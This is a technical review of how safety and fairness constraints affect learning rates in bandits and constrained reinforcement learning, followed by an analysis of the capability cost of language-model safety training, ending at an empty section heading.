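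Hu and colleagues' algorithm also handles delayed feedback, such as when a patient's response to a drug becomes clear only weeks later. A learner may keep repeating a harmful action while it waits for results, so the algorithm requires stronger evidence against the baseline when more results are outstanding. If the delays of all rounds add up to D, the regret grows by a further √(D/δ), and the loss relative to the baseline can grow with the logarithm of D. They prove that the extra √(D/δ) regret is also unavoidable up to logarithms.

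Neither paper solves the website's problem, because a company that always shows the same design has a δ of zero. The guarantee also suits financial losses better than physical harm, because it limits the expected total loss, and a baseline with a positive δ sometimes takes even the worst action. Müller and colleagues suggest running the algorithm only on the actions that the baseline uses. This keeps the guarantee, but the learner can never discover a better action outside this set.

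### An unknown safety limit

A doctor choosing doses can't make up for one dangerous dose with several mild ones, so the safety constraint has to hold in every round. The learner may not know in advance which actions meet it. *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2019) studies this problem for actions described by several numbers, such as the doses of several drugs. Both the loss and the risk are linear functions of these numbers, with unknown coefficients, so the learner can use results from safe actions to estimate the loss and risk of actions it hasn't tried.

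The algorithm begins by taking random actions from a small region known to be safe. It then estimates the unknown coefficients and considers only actions that would be safe under every plausible set of coefficients. Among these, it picks the one that could turn out best.

How much this caution increases regret depends on what Amani and colleagues call the safety gap, the distance between the risk of the best safe action and the limit. If the gap is positive, a short period of random exploration is enough to establish that the best action is safe. The length of this period grows with the inverse square of the gap but only logarithmically with the total number of rounds T. After that, the algorithm's regret is of order √T up to logarithms, like that of an ordinary algorithm. In this linear setting, a positive gap also means that the constraint is slack. If the constraint ruled out a better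 action, the learner could improve on the best safe action by moving slightly closer to the limit.

If the gap is zero, the best action is at the limit, and the learner can never be sure that action is safe. After m rounds of exploration, its estimate of the limit is off by about 1/√m, so it has to stay about that far from the limit. It loses about m in reward during exploration and T/√m afterwards. These losses balance when m is about T^(2/3), so the total regret is also about T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, this is about 10,000, compared with 1,000 for √T. A learner that doesn't know the gap also has to plan for this worse case, although Amani and colleagues describe a variant that estimates the gap during learning and did better in simulations.

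The safety gap is how far the best policy's risk falls below the cap, while the safety margin is how far the safest available policy's risk does. In the earlier problem, where the two actions had risks of 0.3 and 0.1, a cap of 0.2 gives a safety margin of 0.1, because the safer action's risk is 0.1 below the cap. The safety gap is zero, because the best policy mixes the actions until the average risk is exactly 0.2. With a cap of 0.35, the margin is 0.25 and the gap is 0.05. A large margin gives the learner room to experiment from the start, while a large gap means it doesn't need to know the limit precisely.

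Later work suggests that a regret of T^(2/3) is avoidable, which Amani and colleagues had not ruled out. In *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits*, Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh (2020) require every action to earn at least a fixed share of a baseline's reward. Their algorithms achieve a regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, and fall back on the baseline only about log T times. They report that a modified version achieves the same rate in the setting with an unknown risk limit.

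Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026), in *Safety by Design*, also obtain √T, for a learner that sees each patient's characteristics and chooses a dose between zero and a maximum. A zero dose is always safe. The learner gives the highest dose it can be confident is within the limit, and each response improves its estimate for later patients. If it loses about 1/√t through caution in round t, its losses over T rounds add up to only about 2√T. This result relies on the assumption that the random variation in a patient's response shrinks in proportion to the drug's effect, which makes a tiny dose as informative as a full one. Real measurements have some error at any dose, so a learner might learn very little from doses that are clearly safe.

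Most work on this problem limits the expected harm of each action, but Dragazis and Pacchiano limit the harm that actually occurs. Suppose the limit is 1 and a full dose of a drug causes harm of 0.8 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2. A limit on expected harm allows the full dose, but if actual harm may exceed the limit at most 1% of the time, their condition allows only a dose with 71% of the full effect. This reduction would remain even if the drug's effects were fully known, but the paper's regret bound doesn't include it because the bound compares the learner with the best policy under the stricter rule.

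### Finding the best safe action

Sometimes the learner can test unsafe actions without harm, for example in a simulator, and only its final choice has to be safe. Camilleri, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2022), in *Active Learning with Safety Constraints*, analyse how many trials the learner needs in this setting. For each action, they compare the safety gap, which is the distance between its risk and the allowed limit, with the optimality gap, which is how far its reward falls short of the best safe action's.

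The learner can reject an action by showing either that it is unsafe or that it is worse than some action known to be safe, whichever is easier. Suppose one action is only 0.01 worse than the best but exceeds the risk limit by 0.5. The number of trials needed grows with the inverse square of the gap, so proving that the action is worse takes on the order of 10,000 trials, while proving that it is unsafe takes only a few. The constraint makes this problem much easier, but it makes others harder, since an action with a high reward and a risk very close to the limit may take many trials to classify. Camilleri and colleagues keep the number of trials finite by letting the final choice exceed the limit by a small tolerance.

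### Fairness while learning

A fairness constraint can slow learning even when the best policy already satisfies it. In *Fairness in Learning*, Joseph, Kearns and colleagues (2016) consider a lender that sorts applicants into k categories and has to learn how well each category repays. The lender may favour one category over another only if the favoured category's expected repayment is higher. With high probability, this has to hold in every round, including the early ones, when the lender knows little.

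The best policy always lends to the category with the highest expected repayment, so it follows the rule. But a lender that is still learning has to give two categories the same chance of a loan until it can tell them apart, and this can force it to treat alike even categories it can already tell apart. Suppose the lender estimates that category A repays between 70% and 90% of the time, B between 55% and 75%, and C between 40% and 60%. A and B might be equal, so they must have the same chance of a loan, and so must B and C. A and C must therefore have the same chance too, even though A is clearly better.

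Joseph and colleagues give an algorithm that follows this reasoning. It finds the category whose interval has the highest upper end, keeps every category linked to it by a chain of overlapping intervals, and permanently drops the rest. It then chooses at random among those it kept. Its regret is of order √(k³T), ignoring logarithmic factors, compared with √(kT) for the best algorithms without the fairness rule, so the rule multiplies the guaranteed regret by about k.

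On some problems with k categories, any fair algorithm provably needs on the order of k³ rounds before it does substantially better than choosing at random, while an ordinary algorithm needs only about k. Ignoring constants, that is 1,000 rounds instead of 10 when there are ten categories. The proof uses categories whose average rewards lie between about 1/3 and 2/3, in steps of 1/(3k), with a good chance that any two neighbours are exactly equal. Telling neighbours apart takes about k² observations of a category. Until then, a fair algorithm has to choose evenly among all k categories, so collecting k² observations of even one takes about k³ rounds. In each of those rounds, it loses about 1/6 on average compared with always choosing the best category.

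The penalty can be far larger when the lender also sees each applicant's features. If repayment depends linearly on those features, the number of rounds a fair learner needs grows only polynomially with the number of features. But Joseph and colleagues prove that it may grow exponentially if people in each group repay only when they meet every condition on an unknown list, such as having a degree and no earlier default. Without the fairness rule, this problem is easy. A weaker rule, which only requires the lender to treat equally qualified applicants equally, has the same lower bounds because the lender still can't tell who is equally qualified.

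## Safety constraints in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a learner's actions change its situation, whereas in a bandit problem it faces the same choice every round. A robot can therefore make a move that is harmless in itself but leads to a place where every move is dangerous. A safety or fairness constraint can leave the amount of data the learner needs almost unchanged, multiply it many times over, or make good performance unattainable. The outcome depends mainly on whether the learner is allowed small violations and whether it can recover from its mistakes.

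### Constrained Markov decision processes

The standard model is the Markov decision process. At each step, the learner is in one of S states and picks one of A actions. The state and action determine the reward for that step and the probability of each possible next state. For a warehouse robot, the state might be its position and load, and the actions might be the directions it can move. A reward t steps ahead counts γ^t as much as an immediate one, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. If each step's reward is between 0 and 1, the discounted total is at most 1/(1 − γ). This bound is also roughly the number of steps ahead that matter, which is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99.

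A constrained Markov decision process adds a second score for each step, also between 0 and 1, that measures safety. The robot might score 1 for every step at a safe distance from people and 0 for every other step. Let R(π) and C(π) be the expected discounted totals of reward and safety under a policy π. The learner has to

maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≥ b,

where b is the required level of safety. A cap on harm fits the same form, because keeping harm low is the same as keeping its absence high.

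In this notation, the safety margin, also called the Slater constant, is

ζ = max C(π) − b.

If the safest policy reaches a total of 8 and the required level is 7, the margin is 1.

The constraint applies to an average over many runs, so a policy can satisfy it even if some runs are dangerous. The best policy may also have to randomise, as in the two-action problem with a cap on risk, whereas an ordinary Markov decision process always has a best policy that is deterministic.

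### What zero duality gap implies

Developers can apply an ordinary reinforcement learning method to a problem with a safety constraint by adding λ times the safety score to the reward and adjusting the Lagrange multiplier λ. A policy π has reward R(π) and safety score C(π), and it is feasible if C(π) is at least b. For any λ ≥ 0, the maximum of R(π) + λ(C(π) − b) over all policies is at least the best feasible reward, because the second term is never negative for a feasible policy. The duality gap is the lowest such maximum over all λ ≥ 0, minus the best feasible reward. When the gap is positive, no multiplier makes the maximum equal to the best feasible reward.

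*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proved that the duality gap is zero if some policy exceeds the required level of safety. R and C are weighted sums of the discounted time that a policy spends on each state-action pair, even though they depend on its action probabilities in a complicated way. The problem is therefore a linear programme in these times, and linear programmes with a solution have no duality gap.

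The theorem lets a developer find the best feasible reward by solving a series of unconstrained problems. The constraint can still lower the best achievable reward even when the duality gap is zero, because the gap compares the constrained problem with its penalised version, not with the same problem without the constraint. In the two-action problem with a risk cap of 0.2, the constrained problem and the penalised problem at λ = 2 both have a best value of 0.8, so the duality gap is zero. Without the cap, the best value would be 1.

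The theorem also does not limit how much data the learner needs, or guarantee that a policy which is best for the penalised problem satisfies the constraint. It holds only if the set of policies is rich enough. If the learner in the two-action problem had to commit to one action, its best feasible reward would be 0.6, but the lowest penalised value would still be 0.8, leaving a gap of 0.2. When a neural network represents the policies, Paternain and colleagues bound the gap by how closely the network can approximate an arbitrary policy.

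### Allowing small violations or none

Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, work out how much data the constraint adds. Their learner has a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action it asks about. They consider two standards for the final policy:

- **Relaxed feasibility:** the policy's reward is within ε of the best feasible policy's, and its safety total may fall short of b by up to ε.
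- **Strict feasibility:** the policy's reward is within ε of the best feasible policy's, and its safety total is at least b.

In both cases, the learner has to succeed with a high probability that the designer chooses. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of samples needed is:

| Requirement | Samples |
|---|---|
| No constraint | SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) |
| Relaxed feasibility | SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) |
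| Strict feasibility | SA/((1 − γ)⁵ε²ζ²) |

A constraint with a small tolerance does not change the rate, but removing the tolerance multiplies the number of samples needed by 1/((1 − γ)²ζ²). Vaswani and colleagues prove a matching lower bound for strict feasibility when γ is close enough to 1 and ε is small enough, so no algorithm can avoid the extra factor on every such problem.

Consider a problem with 100 states, 10 actions, γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, which is a tenth of the largest possible total. The formulas give a million samples under relaxed feasibility. With a safety margin of 1, they give 100 million under strict feasibility. The extra factor depends heavily on the margin:

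| Safety margin ζ, with γ = 0.9 | Extra factor for strict feasibility |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 100 |
| 5 | 4 |
| 10 | 1 |

In the last row, the margin of 10 equals the largest possible safety total, so the required level must be zero, which every policy meets. Strictness therefore adds no data only when the constraint excludes no policies. More generally, ζ(1 − γ) is the margin as a share of the largest possible total, and the extra factor is one divided by the square of that share. A margin of 10% of the largest possible total multiplies the data by 100, whatever the discount factor.

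Both standards compare the learner with the best feasible policy, so neither rate includes the reward that the constraint takes away at the optimum.

### Where the extra factor comes from

A learner can only estimate how safe a policy is. If its estimates of the safety total may be off by up to Δ, it has to aim for b + Δ to be confident of reaching b.

To see how much reward this loses, take the best feasible policy and replace it at the start of each run, with probability Δ/ζ, by the safest policy. The best feasible policy has a safety total of at least b and the safest has b + ζ, so the mixture reaches at least b + Δ. Each replacement loses at most the largest possible total reward, 1/(1 − γ). The stricter target therefore costs at most

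Δ/ζ × 1/(1 − γ) = Δ/(ζ(1 − γ)).

The multiplier, the reward lost per unit of strictness, is thus at most 1/(ζ(1 − γ)). Vaswani and colleagues' bound is about twice as large because they apply it to an estimated model. To keep the lost reward below ε, the learner needs Δ to be at most εζ(1 − γ).

With N samples per state-action pair, the error in a policy's estimated total is about 1/√(N(1 − γ)³), ignoring logarithms. Under relaxed feasibility, an error of about ε is acceptable, so N = 1/((1 − γ)³ε²). Under strict feasibility, the error must be about ζ(1 − γ)ε, which raises N to 1/((1 − γ)⁵ε²ζ²). Multiplying N by the number of state-action pairs, SA, gives the two rates in the table.

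The relaxed learner avoids the extra data by aiming slightly below b. The best feasible policy then still looks acceptable despite estimation errors, so the learner loses no reward through caution. The learner's multiplier can be large, but this only adds planning steps, which use computation and no new samples.

Vaswani and colleagues illustrate the sensitivity with two actions. One earns the maximum reward but falls short of the required safety by ζ, and the other earns no reward but exceeds the requirement by ζ. The best policy chooses each half the time and, with γ = 0.9, earns 5. If ζ is 1, a learner that underestimates the safe action's safety total by 0.1 chooses that action about 53% of the time and earns 4.74. If ζ is 0.1, the same error makes the safe action appear to only just meet the requirement, so the learner always chooses it and earns nothing.

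The lower bound relies on the same effect. In the hard problems, one action in one state may be slightly better than all the others for both reward and safety. The difference in reward alone is of order εζ(1 − γ), which an unconstrained learner with a tolerance of ε can ignore. Under the constraint, the better action also lets the learner spend less time on a safe route that earns nothing, which raises its reward by about ε. The learner therefore has to examine every action in every state closely enough to detect the difference.

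The learner doesn't have to know the margin ζ in advance. Vaswani and colleagues show that it can estimate ζ to within a factor of two from about SA/((1 − γ)³ζ²) additional samples, which is at most on the order of the strict rate.

### Several constraints, long-run averages and learning without a simulator

Real systems usually have more than one constraint. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos, 2025) extends the method to d constraints. Compared with the single-constraint case, the relaxed bound is d times as large and the strict bound is d³ times as large, which is 4 and 64 times for four constraints.

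They don't prove that the cubic growth is necessary, and it probably isn't. An earlier strict bound that they cite grows only linearly in d, the number of constraints, but has an extra factor of 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, the earlier bound is smaller when there are four or more constraints.

Discounting is a poor fit for a system that must run for years, such as a sensor network with a limit on average power use. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs*, Wei, Li and Yang (2025) judge policies by their long-run average reward and safety per step. Their rates are SAK/ε² for relaxed feasibility and SAK/(ε²ζ²) for strict feasibility, where K is the sum of how long a policy can take to settle into the states it keeps visiting and how much its starting state can affect its total reward or safety. Averages lie between 0 and 1, so ζ is already a fraction of the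 full range, and the extra factor of 1/ζ² is the same as in the discounted case.

The upper bounds also assume a limit on how much a policy's results vary. The lower bound that fully matches the strict rate applies only to learners that sample every action in every state equally often.

Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, study learning without a simulator. The learner has to reach a state before it can try an action there, and it learns over repeated episodes of H steps. It needs about SAH³/ε² episodes under relaxed feasibility and SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) under strict feasibility. The largest possible total is now H, so the extra factor of H²/ζ² is again the inverse square of the margin as a fraction of that total. The lower bound of Vaswani and colleagues carries over with little adaptation, because an online algorithm can be run inside a simulator,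 and one that beat the bound online would also beat it there.

Liu and colleagues assume the learner already knows a safe policy and how safe it is. Even so, their strict guarantee covers only the policy the algorithm returns at the end. They let safe episodes offset unsafe ones when adding up violations, so individual episodes may break the limit.

### When only the final policy has to be safe

A guarantee for the final policy is enough if all the training takes place in simulation. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) make this assumption in *SB-TRPO* and require that the final policy never enter an unsafe state. They argue that a limit above zero makes sense for battery use but not for collisions with people.

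The strict bound of Vaswani and colleagues gives no finite figure when the cap on harm is zero. Harm can't be negative, so even the safest policy can't get below that cap, and its margin ζ is zero. The derivation relies on a positive margin, so the lack of a finite bound doesn't prove that learning is impossible. Wagner and colleagues give a weaker guarantee. In a problem with finitely many states and actions, an idealised version of their method eventually reaches zero harm and the highest reward compatible with it, but they put no limit on how long this takes.

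Existing methods for constrained reinforcement learning reportedly do badly when the cap on harm is zero. Some break the constraint, and others become safe but hardly perform the task. Part of this lost performance comes from the training method. For example, a robot might be able to reach its goal only through a room with a hazard in it. While it is still clumsy, it sometimes hits the hazard. A method that reduces harm as fast as possible at every update teaches the robot to stay out of the room, even though it could have learned to walk around the hazard. Wagner and colleagues prove that Constrained Policy Optimization, a widely used algorithm, gets stuck in this way on a small example, although a policy with zero harm and a higher reward exists.

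Their own method requires each update to achieve only a fixed fraction of the largest possible reduction in harm, which leaves room to improve the reward at the same time. On a standard set of simulated robot tasks, it combined high safety with good task performance.

### Safety during learning

A learner that trains in the real world can do harm before it has a good policy. How much harm a guarantee permits depends on how it counts violations. Suppose a learner exceeds a limit by 1 in 500 episodes and stays below it by 1 in another 500. Its net violation is zero, but its strong violation, which adds up only the excesses, is 500. Strong violation is the relevant measure for patients under anaesthesia, because staying below the limit in one episode does not undo the harm of exceeding it in another.

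*Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) describes an algorithm whose strong violation grows at most logarithmically with the number of episodes T. The algorithm uses a stricter limit than the real one. The buffer between the two limits is large at first and shrinks as the algorithm's estimates improve. If only net violation counted, a large buffer in some episodes could make up for errors in others. Controlling strong violation requires the buffer to shrink no faster than the errors, so that it continues to cover them in each episode.

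Zuo and colleagues' algorithm has regret of order T^(5/6) over T episodes, compared with the usual √T. Ignoring constants, its regret over a million episodes is 100,000 rather than 1,000. They count regret without letting good episodes offset bad ones, and they require the latest policy, rather than the average of all policies, to approach the optimum. Earlier algorithms that met the requirement on the latest policy had regret and strong violation (constraint violation counted without letting safe episodes offset unsafe ones) of order T^(6/7) or worse. Other algorithms achieve √T for both, but guarantee only that the average policy approaches the optimum. The higher regret may therefore be due more to the requirement on the latest policy than to safety, and no lower bound shows that it is unavoidable.

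Some policy must satisfy the constraints with a safety margin. The algorithm uses the size of this margin to limit its multipliers, so it needs the size as an input, but it doesn't need to be given the policy.

#### Starting from a known safe policy

To guarantee zero violation rather than near-constant violation, a learner must already know a safe policy, because it has to choose its first policy before it has any data.

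In *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) make this assumption for systems with several goals, such as speed and energy efficiency, whose relative importance the user specifies. Their algorithm estimates reward optimistically, to encourage exploration, and harm pessimistically. With high probability, every policy it runs satisfies the constraints. After T episodes, the shortfall from the best safe policy is of order 1/√T, so halving it takes four times as many episodes. Both of Liu and colleagues' rates for constrained learning depend on accuracy in the same way. A second version of the algorithm explores safely once and can then use the same data to compute a policy for any set of priorities.

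Li and colleagues also show how the safety guarantee depends on what the learner already knows. If it knows a safe policy but not how much harm that policy causes, it can measure the harm cautiously and keep violations at zero. If it knows neither, it has to search for a safe policy first, and its total violation is then bounded by a constant. The limits apply to expected harm in each case, so an unlucky episode can exceed them.

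A known safe policy is more useful the further it stays from the safety limit. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier algorithm for safe exploration whose regret bound is inversely proportional to this distance. A smaller allowance similarly slowed the website that had to protect its default revenue.

For some physical systems, requiring safety at every step doesn't worsen the rate at which regret grows. In the linear quadratic regulator, a standard model in control engineering, the next state is a linear function of the current state and the control input, plus random noise. The cost is quadratic, so large deviations are penalized disproportionately. *Rate-Optimal Regret for the Safe Learning-based Control* (Hutchinson, Jiang and Alizadeh, 2026) studies a learner that doesn't know the linear function and has to keep the state and input within limits throughout. The paper's algorithm has regret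 of order √T over T steps, which is the best possible rate even without constraints. Earlier work on systems with several dimensions had reached only T^(2/3).

The algorithm first picks the controller that could turn out best. It then blends in a controller known to be safe until it can verify that the combination meets the constraints. This requires a known linear controller that keeps the system stable and satisfies the constraints with a margin, and a bound on how strongly the system can respond.

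The constraints in this result allow a small chance of failure at each step. If the permitted chance is 1%, a run of 10,000 steps may exceed a limit about 100 times. The earlier algorithms kept within their limits for every possible disturbance, but this guarantee required disturbances to be bounded. Hutchinson and colleagues allow unbounded noise, for which no controller could give such a guarantee. Their result therefore doesn't show whether a learner can achieve the √T rate under the stricter kind of constraint.

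#### Safe exploration with human feedback

Developers often train language models by asking people which of two responses they prefer. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, require every version of the model that runs during such training to meet limits on average harmfulness, including the slightly altered versions that the algorithm tests to see which changes help. Training starts from a model that already meets every limit by a margin. The training objective includes a penalty that grows without bound as the model approaches a limit, and the algorithm keeps each update small enough not to cross it.

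To come within ε of the best safe policy, the method needs on the order of ε⁻⁶ + d³ε⁻⁵ sampled conversations, where d is the number of parameters that training adjusts. Halving ε multiplies the first term by 64, whereas methods that work with a table of states need four times as much data. Chen and colleagues describe the leading term as independent of model size, but the second term is smaller only when ε is below about 1/d³. For a model with a billion parameters, that is far smaller than any error a developer could want to reach, so the guarantee has little practical value at that scale.

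In the experiments, the method stayed within the limits throughout training. A standard method that adjusts multipliers exceeded the limits repeatedly but ended closer to the best reward. This is direct evidence that staying safe during training reduces reward, but without a lower bound on the loss, it is unclear how much of it a better algorithm could avoid.

The four approaches to safety during learning differ in what they take for granted:

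| Setting | What the learner must know at the start | What holds during learning |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated episodes | The size of the safety margin | Total violation hardly grows |
| Several objectives | A policy with room to spare, and preferably its expected harm | Every policy meets the limits on expected harm |
| Linear control | A stable controller with room to spare, and a bound on the system's response | The chance of exceeding a limit is small at every step |
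| Human feedback | An initial model with room to spare | Every version of the model meets the limits on average harm |

### Fairness while learning to act

A fairness rule can slow reinforcement learning far more than these safety constraints do. In the lending problem, a lender could favour one category of applicants only if it was really better. Jabbari, Joseph and colleagues (2017), in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, extend this rule so that a learner may favour one action over another only if its long-term reward is higher. The best policy obeys the rule, so the rule doesn't lower the best achievable reward. But Jabbari and colleagues prove that the number of steps needed to learn while always obeying the rule can grow exponentially with the number of states.

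The proof uses a chain of states. In each state, one action moves the learner forward and the other sends it back to the start. Every state gives the same reward, except that the last one may give more. If the last state gives the same reward as the others, the two actions are equally good everywhere, and the rule requires the learner to choose each with equal probability. The learner can't rule out this case until it has seen the last state, so it has to choose this way at every step until it gets there. If reaching the last state takes 20 forward moves in a row, the learner needs about two million steps on average, whereas without the rule it could always move forward and get there in 20. If it takes 30 forward moves, the learner following the rule needs about two billion steps.

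Jabbari and colleagues then relax the rule so that the learner may not favour an action that is substantially worse than another. Discounting makes a distant reward worth little now, so the learner can ignore possibilities far down the chain. The number of steps it needs grows only polynomially with the number of states, but still exponentially with 1/(1 − γ), the number of steps ahead that matter. They prove that this exponential growth is unavoidable too.

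Whether a tolerance reduces the time needed depends on which quantity it applies to. A different relaxation allows the learner to choose a worse action slightly more often than a better one, but not much more often, however small the difference in quality. The learner still has to choose almost evenly until it reaches the end of the chain, so the time remains exponential in the number of states.

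### Mistakes that the learner can't undo

Guarantees for learning by trial and error rely on the learner being able to recover from a bad choice. In episodic problems, the learner returns to a starting state after every H steps. Other analyses assume that the learner can eventually get from any state to any other. Both assumptions may fail for a robot that falls down a flight of stairs, because the damage may be permanent.

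Suppose a familiar route earns 0.5 per step, while an unfamiliar one either earns 1 per step or leads to a trap where the learner earns nothing from then on. The learner can find out which only by taking the unfamiliar route. If it does so after s of its T steps, it has lost 0.5s if the route is good and will lose 0.5(T − s) if it is a trap. These two losses add up to 0.5T, so at least one of them is 0.25T or more. The same is true of the expected losses if the learner chooses the moment at random. Any strategy therefore has regret that grows in proportion to T in at least one of the two cases. In an ordinary bandit problem, the learner could try the unfamiliar option a few times and go back if it was worse.

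In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) define safety in terms of the learner's ability to return to its starting state. The learner starts with a belief about how its actions affect the world, such as a rough map of the terrain, and may use only policies that keep the probability of being able to return above a chosen level. It therefore can't enter a trap that the map shows, or take an unfamiliar route at all if the map leaves too much doubt about getting back.

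Even with such a belief, finding the best exploration policy that meets the requirement is NP-hard. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore search only a subset of the policies that are safe according to the belief, which may not include the best one. In simulations that included exploring the surface of Mars, their method explored more effectively than standard methods, which can get stuck because they head for unfamiliar places without checking for a way back. The safety constraint improved exploration here, but only because the learner had prior information about where it could get stuck.

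## What safety training costs language models

Few of the theorems so far apply directly to language models, so the evidence on how much safety training reduces their performance comes mainly from tests. Developers first train a model to predict text, which gives it most of its abilities. They then usually train it further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Researchers compare the model's test scores before and after this safety training.

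The alignment tax, in its original, informal sense, is a fall in capability scores. *What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) cites *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) for the term.

### Lost capability and other costs

Safety training can reduce a model's capability, and it takes computing power, data and staff time. Some methods also use more computing power for every answer, for example by generating several candidates and picking the safest. Safety work can also delay a release. A method may reduce one of these burdens by increasing another.

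Early studies measured how models' capabilities changed after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training favours the kind they prefer. Young reports that Ouyang and colleagues (2022), who used RLHF to train models to follow instructions, found "minimal regressions" on standard language tasks. Bai and colleagues (2022) found that RLHF lowered the scores of small models, while large ones kept or improved theirs. Lin and colleagues (2024) compared ways of reducing the loss of capability and got the best trade-off by averaging the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, from before and after RLHF. Huang and colleagues (2025) found that safety training harms reasoning more than other abilities.

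### Safety and capability as directions

Young proposes a geometric model of these losses. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of d numbers, which is a point in d-dimensional space. Young assumes that moving this point in one direction, v, makes the model's behaviour safer and moving it in another, c, improves some capability. Safety training shifts the point by at most B, because developers usually penalise large departures from the model's original behaviour. The safety gain is how far the shift goes along v, and the change in capability is how far it goes along c.

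Let α be the angle between v and c. The safety direction v then consists of a part along c, of length cos α, and a part at right angles to c, of length sin α. If training changes the capability by ΔC, it moves the point a distance ΔC along c. By Pythagoras's theorem, this leaves at most √(B² − ΔC²) for movement at right angles to c, and the best use of that movement is along the second part of v. The largest possible safety gain is therefore

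ΔS = ΔC cos α + √(B² − ΔC²) sin α.

This equation gives the Pareto frontier between safety and capability. If capability must not change, ΔC is zero and the safety gain is B sin α.

Young defines the tax rate τ as cos² α. With several capabilities, τ is the squared length of the part of v that lies in the space their directions span. The safety gain that leaves them all unchanged is then

B√(1 − τ).

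For B = 1, safety can improve by 0.98 without reducing capability when the tax rate is 0.04, and by 0.80 when the rate is 0.36. A modest overlap between safety and capability therefore removes very little of the possible gain.

### What the tax rate leaves out

The tax rate measures how strongly safety and capability interact, but not whether they conflict, because squaring the cosine discards its sign. A tax rate of 0.36 can mean that cos α is 0.6 or −0.6. With B = 1, a shift along the safety direction gains 1 unit of safety in both cases, but it raises capability by 0.6 if the cosine is positive and lowers it by 0.6 if it is negative. In the positive case, a developer who only wants to avoid losing capability could take the full safety gain, because the constraint is slack. Young's formula gives a gain of 0.80 because it holds capability fixed, which also rules out improving it.

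This leads Young to misdescribe the extreme case, α = 0, as a linear and unavoidable trade-off, and the March 2026 revision keeps this description. At α = 0 the frontier becomes ΔS = ΔC, so safety and capability rise together. The unavoidable trade-off is at 180 degrees, where ΔS = −ΔC. The paper also includes a corollary about a "negative tax", in which improving a capability also improves safety, so the error is in the interpretation, not the formula.

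The sign also matters for Young's main prediction, that safety training will lower each capability in proportion to its tax rate. In the model, a shift of length B along v changes a capability by B cos α. The change can therefore be a gain, and its size is proportional to the square root of the tax rate. A capability with a rate of 0.36 should change three times as much as one with a rate of 0.04, rather than the nine times that Young's prediction implies.

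Young also argues that holding a capability fixed can improve the trade-off between two safety goals, such as harmlessness and helpfulness. This would contradict the set-inclusion argument, since fixing a capability only removes options. The apparent improvement comes from a change of units. Suppose that B = 1, the two goals are at right angles, and the capability has a cosine of 0.6 with one and −0.6 with the other. Without a constraint, the largest equal gain in both goals is 0.71. With the capability fixed, the most that either goal can gain alone falls to 0.8. Young's formula gives an equal gain of 0.88, but as a fraction of that 0.8. The actual gain is 0.88 × 0.8, or 0.71 as before, so the constraint is free in this example but doesn't improve the trade-off.

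The linearity assumption is harder to assess. Any smooth function is nearly linear over small enough changes, and Young restricts the model to these, acknowledging that the directions may change as training moves the model further. Even for small changes, c gives the direction in which a score rises fastest but not how fast it rises, so two capabilities with the same tax rate can lose very different amounts. A shift at right angles to c can still lower a capability that the original training has already brought close to its peak, because near the peak the loss depends on curvature. Young's paper contains no experiments, so it is unclear how well the tax rate predicts real losses.

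### Why ordinary abilities need not suffer

A rule against helping with harmful requests doesn't restrict how a model solves an equation. If a model can tell harmful requests from mathematical ones and has enough capacity to handle both, it can refuse the harmful ones and still give the same mathematical solutions. The rule therefore doesn't lower the highest mathematics score such a model can reach.

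*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) contains a formula that leads to the same conclusion. Suppose a reward model, a program that rates answers, gives each answer a safety score r. Training maximises the average score minus λ times the drift, which is the KL divergence between the trained model's answers and the original's. The drift is zero if each answer has the same probability under both models. In the best possible model, the probability of each answer is its original probability times e^(r/λ), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. If all answers to a mathematics question are equally safe, they all get the same factor, and the rescaling cancels it. Ideal safety training would therefore leave the model's answers to that question unchanged.

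Suppose the original model refuses a harmful request half the time, refusal scores 1, compliance scores 0, and λ is 0.5. The factor for refusal is e², or about 7.4, so the probability of refusal rises to 88%. The drift is 0.33, and the KL divergence in the other direction is 0.43. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the gain in average score always equals λ times the sum of these two divergences, which here is 0.5 × (0.33 + 0.43), or 0.38, matching the rise from 0.5 to 0.88. They also show how to estimate the best score for any amount of drift using only the original model's answers, before any safety training.

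Real training methods fall well short of this limit. In a safety experiment on a model with 7 billion parameters, Monteiro Paes and colleagues tuned three standard methods and found that each gained substantially less reward than was possible for the same drift. Best-of-N, which has the unchanged model write N answers and returns the one with the highest score, came close to the limit throughout. At the high end, it needed almost 10,000 answers per request, so a developer would avoid the unnecessary drift but pay vastly more to run the model. Drift is also only a proxy for lost capability, since a model can change its style a lot without losing any ability.

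Errors in the reward model can also reduce performance, because the factor e^(r/λ) magnifies them. If the reward model scores one answer 0.5 too high, ideal training multiplies that answer's odds by an extra factor of 2.7 when λ is 0.5, and 148 when λ is 0.1. A reward model that scores vague answers as safer than they are would make even a perfectly trained model vaguer on ordinary questions. That loss would come from how the developer expressed the safety requirement.

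### Three ways to make a reasoning model safe

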